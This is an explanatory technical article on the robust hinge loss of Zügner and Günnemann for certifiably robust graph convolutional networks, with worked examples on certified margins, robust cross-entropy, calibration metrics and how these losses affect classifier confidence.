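# Robust hinge losses: training for a certified margin without rewarding overconfidence

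## Certified margins, training losses and calibrated confidence

A robust hinge loss is a training objective for classifiers that must withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. It penalizes the classifier whenever an allowed change could bring the score of the correct class within a chosen margin of another class's score, and is otherwise zero. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed it under that name for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They argued that an earlier objective, robust cross-entropy, encourages false certainty as well as robustness because it always rewards a larger margin, so they stopped the reward at a fixed margin.

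Judging that argument requires tools from research on certification and calibration. Certification methods prove that small changes to an input cannot change the prediction, while calibration methods measure whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Logits, margins and the worst case

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. To keep the arithmetic small, let two numbers describe each photograph, and let the classifier compute a weighted sum of them for each class. The weights are (1, 1) for cat, (0.5, 0) for dog and (−1, 2) for fox. A photograph with the numbers (2, 1) then gets the scores 3, 1 and 0. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

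$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here it gives 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for fox. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence is the top probability, 84.4%.

The margin of one class over another is the difference between their logits. Cat has a margin of 2 over dog and 3 over fox. A prediction holds as long as the predicted class's margin over every other class stays positive.

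An adversarial change is an alteration of the input chosen to make the prediction wrong. A robustness claim must specify which changes it covers. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) let an attacker who knows the whole classifier shift every input number by at most ε. Zügner and Günnemann use binary inputs that record whether a word occurs in a paper, so they limit how many entries the attacker may flip per node and in total.

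The worst-case margin is the smallest margin that any allowed change can produce. For a linear classifier it has an exact formula, because the attacker's best move is to push each number by the full ε in whichever direction hurts:

$$m_k^{\text{worst}} = m_k - \varepsilon \,\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_1$$

The last factor, the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights, is 1.5 for cat against dog and 3 for cat against fox. With ε = 0.5 the margins shrink to 1.25 and 1.5, so the prediction is safe. With ε = 1.2 they shrink to 0.2 and −0.6. Fox can then overtake cat even though dog was the runner-up on the clean input (the photograph before any change), so a robustness check has to cover every other class.

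### From the worst case to a certified margin

Deep networks have no such formula. Most use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit that a change to the input can switch on or off doubles the number of cases to check, and a few hundred such units produce far more combinations than any computer can list. Katz and colleagues proved that the complete verification problem for these networks is NP-complete, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that exact methods could take up to several hours for a single example on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Training would need that computation at every step.

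Running an attack takes less compute, but it can overestimate the worst-case margin, because a change the attack missed may leave a smaller one. Raghunathan and colleagues warn that training against attacks moves the optimizer toward parameters where the attack is weakest, since the loss looks smallest there.

A certified margin is a lower bound on the worst-case margin that a computer can calculate quickly. If it is positive against every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction, including changes from attacks that nobody has yet devised. The bound can be loose, as the example shows if we bound each logit separately instead of tracking the difference between the two. With ε = 0.5, the cat logit can fall to 2 and the fox logit can rise to 1.5, which certifies a margin of 0.5. The exact worst-case margin is larger, at 1.5, because no single change produces both extremes. The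 second number would have to go down for one and up for the other.

| | Cat over dog | Cat over fox |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the clean input | 2 | 3 |
| Worst-case margin, ε = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Certified margin from separate bounds, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case margin, ε = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Certified margin from separate bounds, ε = 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

At ε = 0.8 the prediction is stable, but the bound fails to prove it. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of weakness. Showing weakness requires an actual change to the input that flips the prediction, and for some inputs neither a proof of stability nor such a change is found. Zügner and Günnemann report such undecided nodes in their graphs.

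### Where certificates come from

One family of methods propagates bounds through the network layer by layer. In interval bound propagation, each layer receives a box with a centre and a radius. The layer's weights map the centre, and their absolute values map the radius; *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the formulas. A convex relaxation keeps more information. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, the box allows any output from 0 to 3. At an input of 1, where the true output is 1, the tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph, a triangle, allows only 1 to 1.5. Zügner and Günnemann use the triangle, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. They then take its dual, a related problem in which any admissible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the margin. One evaluation is enough for a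 certificate, and gradients flow through it, so the bound can be used in training. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the loose interval bounds are the method of choice for training because they are easier to optimize, while tighter bounds are preferred for verification after training.

A known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without any propagation of bounds. The constant L is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L limits the logit vector, both measured in Euclidean distance, then the margin m between the top two classes yields a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction cannot change:

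$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The example has m = 2 and L ≈ 2.31, so R ≈ 0.61, while the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is 1.34. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives an L too large to be useful, so designers build layers whose constant is at most 1. Without a small L, a large margin is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. They compare it with a Lipschitz-bounded network that has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

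Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most frequent class. If the winner's probability is at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than the certified radius R can alter the vote:

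$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}$$

The symbol $\Phi^{-1}$ stands for the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The method treats the network as a black box, which let Cohen and colleagues certify classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, when other certificates could not reach that scale. It costs many forward passes per input, though, and because the probabilities are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also covers only the smoothed classifier, never the network underneath.

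All these guarantees are proved for real numbers, and they can fail in software. Brau and colleagues cite a study by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, a model counted as certified on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, even though there were many adversarial examples within the stated radius.

### Certified accuracy and the certified share

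If the photograph in the example showed a fox, every number in the table would stay the same, and so would the certificate. It would still prove that all photographs within ε = 0.5 get the label "cat", but that label would be wrong for each of them. Brau and colleagues make the general point that around a confident error, a certificate guarantees only that the error persists.

The certified share is the proportion of inputs whose prediction is provably stable. Certified accuracy is the proportion whose prediction is both provably stable and correct. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 test photographs right, and certificates cover 60 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 errors, then its clean accuracy is 80%, its certified share is 75% and its certified accuracy is 60%. The two computations differ only in whether they use the margins of the predicted class over the others, which establish stability, or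 those of the true class, which establish both stability and correctness. Without labels, only the certified share can be computed.

Both figures can be interpreted only alongside the size of the allowed change. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, their best certified accuracy was 12%. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack, so a low value can reflect a fragile network or a loose bound.

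### The hinge loss and cross-entropy

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and the choice of loss decides how much margin is worth having. The ordinary hinge loss comes from support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. For a margin m of the correct class over the other, it is

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}}(m) = \max(0,\; 1 - m)$$

The hinge loss falls with slope −1 as the margin m increases, reaches zero at m = 1 and stays there. With more than two classes, one can sum the terms for all the wrong classes. The threshold of 1 is a convention, and it matters only because support vector machines also penalize large weights. Without that penalty, a classifier with positive margins could meet any threshold by multiplying all its logits by a large enough constant.

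Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class y. Written in margins, it becomes

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-m_k}\Big)$$

With two classes, its curve is close to a line of slope −1 at strongly negative margins, bends gently around zero, and then approaches the axis without touching it.

| Margin | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
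|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, two classes | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

Doubling all the weights in the cat example makes the difference concrete. The logits become 6, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises from 84% to 98%. If the photograph does show a cat, cross-entropy falls from 0.17 to 0.02, while the hinge loss was zero before and remains zero. No prediction changes anywhere. The worst-case margins double too, but the largest ε that the prediction survives is the same as before, since a margin in logits is not a distance in the input. (Temperature scaling, a correction after training, uses the same freedom in the other direction when it shrinks all logits.)

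Applied to clean inputs, cross-entropy and hinge loss encourage large margins but do not limit how much of a margin an attacker can remove, as Raghunathan and colleagues note. Robust cross-entropy and the robust hinge loss therefore use certified margins.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions that it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

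$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A reliability diagram shows how near a classifier comes. It sorts test predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and bars above it mean underconfidence.

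Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, weighting each by its share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 95%, of which 48 (80%) are right. The second has 40 with a mean confidence of 60%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident, so the reliability diagram is still worth printing.

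Bins can also hide errors. If half of a bin is overconfident and the other half is underconfident by the same amount, the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues showed that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for reasons like this, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this finding as its reason for adding the Brier score. A classifier can also reach an ECE of zero by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which doesn't help distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

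Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score avoid the bins. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities achieve the best expected score, and both also reward a classifier for separating sure cases from doubtful ones. Negative log-likelihood is cross-entropy computed on test data. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)^2$$

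For the photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the Brier score is 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.64 if it is a fox. The negative log-likelihoods are 0.17 and 3.17. If the animal is a fox, doubling the weights raises the Brier score to 1.96 and the negative log-likelihood to 6.02. The Brier score can never exceed 2, but negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so a few highly confident errors can dominate it while hardly changing the Brier score.

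The worry about overconfidence goes back largely to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, they found that the average confidence of a five-layer network from the 1990s closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models can be underconfident instead. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, old and new, were the best calibrated.

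Language models can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the model and the data. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECE values above 0.3 on mathematical problems for every base model tested, chiefly from overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on logical reasoning and underconfident on easier science questions. Guo and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues studied networks trained without certificates, so their results do not establish whether a certified network would be overconfident or underconfident.

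## Why worst-case cross-entropy keeps raising the margin, and when that produces overconfidence

Training on propagated bounds usually uses a loss that comes from Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018). For each training example, they wanted to minimize the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. Finding that maximum takes too much computation for a deep network, so they minimized an upper bound on it. When the loss is cross-entropy, Zügner and Günnemann call this bound robust cross-entropy.

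### From certified margins to a bound on the worst loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the margins and rises whenever one of them shrinks. A certified margin $\underline{m}_k$ is never larger than the margin that remains after an allowed change, so putting $-\underline{m}_k$ in place of $-m_k$ gives a value that no allowed change can exceed:

$$\max_{x'} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x') \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_k}\Big) = \ell_{\text{RCE}}$$

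The proof uses only the two properties just named, and Wong and Kolter point out that the hinge loss also depends only on differences between logits. Inverting the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of the correct class, $e^{-\ell_{\text{RCE}}}$, which we call the worst-case probability.

The cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0 shows how loose the bound can be. At ε = 0.5, the most harmful allowed change raises the cross-entropy from 0.17 to 0.31, which still leaves "cat" at 73%. Putting the two exact worst-case margins, 1.25 and 1.5, into the formula gives a higher cross-entropy of 0.41, or 66%, because the formula combines the change that most favours dog with a different change that most favours fox. The looser margins from separate bounds, 0.75 and 0.5, give 0.73, or 48%. Training on those bounds updates the model as if "cat" had a probability of about one half, although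 no allowed change can lower it below 73%.

Even so, training with worst-case cross-entropy does make networks more robust. Wong and Kolter used it to train a small convolutional network on handwritten digits to a clean error of 1.80%, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 5.82%. After ordinary training, the same network had a clean error of 1.07%, but an attack within the same limit raised it to 81.68%.

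Later methods kept the construction and changed what surrounds it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, name cross-entropy as the typical loss to put the bounds into. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the best results now come from mixing the bound with an adversarial loss, which is the loss on a changed input that an attack has found. One such mixture, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

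$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{RCE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$$

Another, CC-IBP, averages the margins before they enter the cross-entropy. A third, SABR, propagates bounds only for a small box around an attacked input. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several of these methods with equal effort. They found that SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, and that recent progress had been smaller than earlier papers claimed. All three methods use cross-entropy, so a larger margin lowers the loss whatever the weighting, and this is the property that matters for confidence.

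### A slope that shrinks but never reaches zero

With two classes, robust cross-entropy and the size of its slope are

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where m is the certified margin. The slope equals one minus the worst-case probability, so the push on an example is as strong as the probability still missing from the correct class. The last row of the table translates slopes into training effort. It gives the time a margin would need to climb from zero if it moved exactly as fast as the slope pushes it.

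| Certified margin | 0.405 | 2.197 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability | 60% | 90% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Size of the slope | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Time to get there from zero | 0.9 | 10 | 152 | 22,035 |

The reward has no upper limit, but it runs out quickly in practice. Going from 90% to 99.3% takes about fourteen times as long as reaching 90% did, and a training run of ordinary length will stop well short of a margin of 10 if this is the only force at work. (Some designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks complain of the opposite fault, that cross-entropy stops raising margins too early.)

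A real network, however, can lower the loss just by scaling up its last layer, much like doubling the weights in the cat example. This always works if all training examples already have positive certified margins. Doubling a margin of 2.197 this way cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012 without changing any prediction or certificate.

If even one training example lacks a certificate, the best scale for the logits is finite. For an example with a margin of −1, doubling all logits raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13, and further scaling increases it almost in proportion. Penalties on large weights, which are common in this field, also limit the scale. Zügner and Günnemann used a small one together with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Kaulen and colleagues included another in their search because it had proved useful in certified training.

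### The argument for false certainty

Zügner and Günnemann observe that deep networks are often overconfident, effectively assigning a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. They argue that under robust cross-entropy, the same tendency affects the certified margins. The network's predictions then become both stable and very certain, even after the worst allowed change.

The consequence for confidence follows from the definition of a certified margin. Every input x′ that an attacker can reach has margins at least as large as the certified ones, so

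$$p_y(x') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_k}} \quad \text{for every allowed } x'$$

A worst-case probability of 90% therefore means at least 90% confidence everywhere in the allowed region, including at the unchanged input. The inequality holds for any class substituted for y, including a wrong one. If a network has a worst-case confidence of at least 90% on a group of new inputs and is right on 70% of them, it is overconfident by at least 20 points on that group. An attacker can't bring its confidence on the errors below 90% by any allowed change.

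The argument that robust cross-entropy makes networks falsely certain rests on the shape of the loss rather than on measurements in the 2019 paper. The paper's results table compares robust cross-entropy with the hinge loss on robustness and accuracy. Its plot of worst-case margins during training has curves for ordinary training and the hinge loss, but none for robust cross-entropy.

One result in the table suggests that some of the continued push for larger margins produced real stability beyond the trained limit. Zügner and Günnemann trained their networks to withstand 12 changed word entries. On Citeseer, a citation network of 3,312 papers, nodes kept their certificates up to 18.6 changes on average with robust cross-entropy, against 15.5 with the hinge loss on labeled nodes. Robust cross-entropy also had the higher average on the other two graphs. Multiplying the logits by a constant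 cannot produce this difference, because it leaves every certificate unchanged.

### When the best margin is finite

Ordinary cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities minimize its expected value. If 80% of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, the best margin for "cat" over a single rival is log 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives a confidence of exactly 80%. A larger margin would raise the total loss on the other 20% by more than it lowers the total loss on the 80%. With noisy labels, enough data and a network that cannot memorize them, confidence therefore does not grow without limit, even though raising the margin for an example's given label always lowers the loss on that example.

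Memorization removes this protection. Once a network fits every training label, including the noisy ones, the 20% no longer penalizes larger logits, so scaling them up always lowers the training loss. The same happens when the data have no label noise and the network can separate them. The network becomes overconfident if it is then less accurate on new inputs than on the training data. A model trained on its own predictions for unlabeled data can also become overconfident, because training treats its wrong predictions as certain labels.

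The gap between accuracy on labeled and unlabeled nodes differs considerably among the graphs in the 2019 paper. With robust cross-entropy on Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann report an accuracy of 99% on the labeled nodes and 69% on the unlabeled ones. Only a tenth of the nodes had labels, and each node had 3,703 word entries, so the model could easily memorize the labeled nodes. On PubMed, which has nearly 20,000 nodes and 500 word entries per node, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. If robust cross-entropy produced overconfidence in these experiments, it most likely did so on Citeseer and least likely on PubMed.

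### How the same loss can leave a network underconfident

Replacing ordinary margins by certified ones also shifts the best confidence, and a very small classifier is enough to see in which direction. Let the input be one number x, and let the margin of class A over class B be wx. Half the inputs lie at +1, where 80% of the labels are A, and half at −1, where 80% are B. The attacker may shift x by up to ε. An example whose label fits its position then has a worst-case margin of w(1 − ε), and one whose label does not fit has −w(1 + ε). Minimizing robust cross-entropy over w gives:

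| Allowed shift ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight w | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Confidence on clean inputs | 80% | 73% | 58% | 50% |

At ε = 0.5 every prediction is provably stable and 80% of them are right, yet the classifier reports a confidence of only 58%. The attacker reduces the margin on correctly and incorrectly classified examples alike, which further raises the already high loss on the misclassified ones. From ε = 0.6 on, the classifier minimizes its loss by reporting 50% for everything. So robust cross-entropy is not a proper scoring rule for clean inputs, even though ordinary cross-entropy is. This result depends on the classifier being so simple. A network flexible enough to keep its margin constant throughout each allowed region would lose no margin to the attacker, and its reported confidence would return to 80%.

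Loose bounds can have the same effect on data without any noise. Suppose the same classifier is trained on data where every label matches the sign of x, with 60% of the inputs at a distance of 1 from zero and 40% at a distance of 0.5. If the attacker can shift x by 0.4, every worst-case margin is positive for positive w, and with exact bounds the best w is infinite. If the certification method instead deducts 0.75w rather than 0.4w, the certified margins become 0.25w and −0.25w, and the best w drops to 1.62. The classifier then gets every input right with an average confidence of 78%. Wong and Kolter could certify a similar share in practice, just under 60% of the test images in a dataset of photographed house numbers.

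How far this carries over to deep networks depends on how loose the bounds still are when training ends. Training on interval bounds seems to tighten them. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that in deep linear networks the bounds start out looser when the network is wider or deeper, and tighten as it is trained on them. In experiments, they also found high tightness in ReLU networks after every interval-bound training method they tested. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) derives a related result, that the training converges to a state in which certified accuracy closely reflects true robustness.

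De Palma and colleagues attribute a significant loss of clean performance to the looseness of interval bounds. The tightening of these bounds during training suggests that performance drops because training is restricted to weights on which this crude bounding method works well. In a trained network, that restriction is then a more likely cause of low confidence than any remaining slack in the bounds.

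### Measured logits and confidence

The closest direct measurements come from adversarial training, which applies cross-entropy to attacked inputs. It also rewards larger margins without limit, but it raises the margin that remains after an attack rather than a certified margin.

Margins in adversarially trained networks are small. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares ResNet-18 image classifiers after ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After adversarial training, the gap between the two highest logits was most often close to zero and rarely exceeded 5. The highest logit was also much smaller than after ordinary training. Individual images with smaller gaps were still less likely to be classified robustly, so these results do not show that small margins cause robustness. Small margins appear to result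 from training a network to classify attacked images as well as clean ones.

For *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) collected 71 adversarially trained networks of various designs from a public leaderboard and trained a counterpart of each architecture without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were generally less confident in both their correct and wrong predictions, including on clean images. The comparison is imperfect because some of the robust networks were trained on extra data that their counterparts did not have. The study also measures overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, which a network can lower by being less confident in all its predictions.

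In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing whether the lower confidence is too low. Their attacks changed the confidence of each prediction but kept the predicted class, so accuracy stayed fixed and any change in calibration error came from confidence alone. The table gives the calibration errors in percent, computed like the ECE but with the same number of predictions in each bin. The attacks could shift each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

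| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Attack raises confidence | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Attack lowers confidence | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |

Raising or lowering confidence made calibration worse for the ordinary networks. When the adversarially trained networks' confidence was raised, their calibration error fell by nearly half on CIFAR-10 and almost disappeared on ImageNet, while lowering their confidence increased the error. These networks must therefore have been underconfident on balance, whereas Zügner and Günnemann feared overconfidence. Temperature scaling after training might correct much of this general underconfidence.

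Grabinski and colleagues report a lower average calibration error for robust networks on CIFAR-10, which seems to contradict Emde and colleagues. The two sets of figures are hardly comparable, though, because Grabinski's error for ordinary networks on clean images is about twenty times as high as Emde's. Both studies' results are consistent with adversarial training lowering confidence.

There are two reasons to expect certified training to lower it further. First, robust cross-entropy is an upper bound on the worst-case loss and the adversarial loss is a lower bound, so the same network has a higher loss under certified training, and scaling up its logits is less likely to reduce that loss. Second, certified networks generally do far worse on clean images than conventionally trained ones, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and a network that fits its training data poorly is unlikely to undergo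 the runaway scaling described above. Easy data such as handwritten digits, where nearly every image gets a certificate, could be an exception. Margins could still grow large there, but a confidence of 99% would then be close to the actual accuracy.

This expectation is an inference from attacks to certificates, and the usual evaluations of certified training don't test it. Wong and Kolter found that the images their digit network misclassified tended to have smaller certified radii. That is some evidence against the idea that a network's errors are its firmest predictions, but a radius measures distance between inputs, not confidence. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy, the two standard measures that Kaulen and colleagues describe, are even less informative about confidence, since doubling every logit in the network would change neither.

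## Writing the robust hinge loss and training with it

The robust hinge loss replaces the open-ended reward of robust cross-entropy with a target margin M. For an input of class y with certified margins $\underline{m}_k$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RH}} = \sum_{k \neq y} \max(0,\; M - \underline{m}_k)$$

Each wrong class adds its shortfall below M, and a class that meets the target adds nothing. Zügner and Günnemann's formula uses negated margins, so each term is max(0, p + M), but the value is the same. The loss never falls when a certified margin shrinks, so Wong and Kolter's theorem applies to it too. This means no allowed change can raise the ordinary hinge loss with threshold M above the robust hinge loss.

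The robust hinge loss works with any certificate, as long as gradients can flow through its bound. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) combines the loss with bounds from polyhedra abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. The paper also offers a binary cross-entropy loss on each wrong class separately, which again rewards larger margins without limit.

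### What a loss of zero proves

If the loss is zero, every certified margin is at least M. When M is positive, the correct class has a higher logit than every other class under any allowed change, so the prediction is both stable and correct. Zügner and Günnemann describe this as a margin of at least M to the decision boundary, measured here in logits.

With M = 0, the loss can be zero even when the certified margin is exactly zero. An attacker might then make two logits equal, and the prediction would depend on how the software breaks ties. The formula in Wong and Kolter's robustness guarantee has this gap because it requires margins of at least zero, although the sentence below it requires margins greater than zero. Exact ties would normally be too rare to matter, but a hinge loss with M = 0 stops increasing a margin once it reaches zero, so many training inputs could end up very close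 to a tie. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines the loss with M > 0.

The table compares the two robust losses on three inputs with two wrong classes each. M is 2.197, Zügner and Günnemann's target for labeled nodes. The "push" is how much the loss falls per unit increase in each margin.

| Certified margins | Robust hinge loss | Push on each margin | Robust cross-entropy | Push on each margin |
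|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 1.2 | 0.997 | 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 and 0.22 |
| 3.0 and 2.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 and 0.07 |
| −0.5 and 4.0 | 2.697 | 1 and 0 | 0.98 | 0.62 and 0.01 |

Only the hinge stops at margins of 3.0 and 2.5. Below the target, however, it pushes harder than robust cross-entropy, and it pushes with the same force whether a margin is 0.01 or 3 short. An input with margins of 3.0 and 1.2 already has a certificate, and the hinge still penalizes it. (Any total below M proves stability, because no single shortfall can then reach M. A total above M proves nothing either way when several classes fall short.)

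One could also penalize only the closest wrong class. This penalty reaches zero on the same inputs as the sum and gives the same values in the table, where at most one class falls short at a time. But with certified margins of 1.0 and 1.2, the sum is 2.194 and has a nonzero gradient for both margins, while the closest-class penalty is 1.197 and has a nonzero gradient only for the smaller one. The sum also grows with the number of classes. If a network with seven classes has certified margins of zero throughout, its robust hinge loss is 13.2 and its robust cross-entropy is 1.95. The hinge's gradients with respect to the margins then have magnitudes that add up to 6, whereas those of any cross-entropy always add up to less than 1. The number of classes therefore affects how much the hinge outweighs a cross-entropy term added to it.

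### Why clean cross-entropy stays in the objective

Zügner and Günnemann do add such a term. For labeled nodes they minimize

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{RH}} + \ell_{\text{CE}}$$

where the cross-entropy uses the logits of the clean input. On its own, the hinge would treat all logits that meet the target as equally good, so it would give no guidance on how confident the network should be beyond that point.

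The clean term also keeps the looseness of the bounds from directly affecting the predicted probabilities. Robust cross-entropy is computed only from the relaxed network. For the cat photograph, it used the 48% from separate bounds, whereas clean cross-entropy uses the 84% that the classifier actually outputs. Zügner and Günnemann consider this use of the exact network a strong advantage of their objective.

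Once every training input meets the target margin M, the hinge is zero and only clean cross-entropy remains. Zügner and Günnemann's conference poster marks the hinge terms as zero "if all nodes are robust", but that condition is slightly too weak, since a robust node's margin can still be below M.

Clean cross-entropy also keeps rewarding larger margins, however large they already are. Suppose an input has certified margins of 3.0 and 2.5 and clean margins of 4.0 and 3.5. Doubling the logits leaves the hinge at zero and cuts the clean cross-entropy from 0.047 to 0.001. It also doubles the certified margins, which raises the worst-case probability of the correct class from 88% to 99%. The hinge removes the direct reward for worst-case certainty, but that certainty can still grow as a by-product of clean confidence. Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge part of this when they discuss unlabeled nodes.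 They write that the classifier need not become less certain in general, because the cross-entropy term is unchanged and the hinge is zero for a classifier that is already robust.

Reaching zero hinge loss requires a minimum confidence on the clean training input, which is 90% with a single rival class and M = 2.197. That can be too high when labels are noisy. Consider again a group of similar photographs of which 80% show cats, with one rival class, exact bounds and a network flexible enough to keep its margin constant throughout each allowed region. Robust cross-entropy is lowest at 80% confidence, but the combined loss is lowest at a margin of 2.197, or 90% confidence. Below that margin, each unit of increase lowers the hinge loss on the 80% by 0.8 and raises it on the other 20% by only 0.2, and the clean cross-entropy is too weak to offset the net decrease. Above that margin, the loss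 on the 20% pushes the margin back down. If the network memorizes the labels, this push disappears and confidence can grow beyond 90%.

The combined loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule for clean inputs, and in this example it causes overconfidence where robust cross-entropy causes none. This weakens the general claim that a hinge protects against false certainty. The protection depends on M, label noise, and whether the network can memorize the labels.

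### One training step

At each step, Zügner and Günnemann draw 20 labeled nodes at random and collect all nodes within two links of them. Their network has one hidden layer and mixes information between neighbours, so words in those nearby papers can also affect a prediction. In a smaller example, a paper without citations contains the first two of four possible words, and the attacker can add or delete one word. The network has a single hidden ReLU with word weights 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, so the unit's input is 0.2. The margin of the correct class over its only rival is 1.5 plus twice the unit's output, or 1.9.

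The step begins by bounding the hidden unit's input. Deleting the second word raises this input the most, to 0.6, and deleting the first lowers it the most, to −0.4. On a real graph, the same calculation selects the most harmful flips within each neighbour's limit, weights them by that neighbour's influence, and adds up the largest ones until the overall budget runs out. Zügner and Günnemann prove that no tighter bounds exist for this layer.

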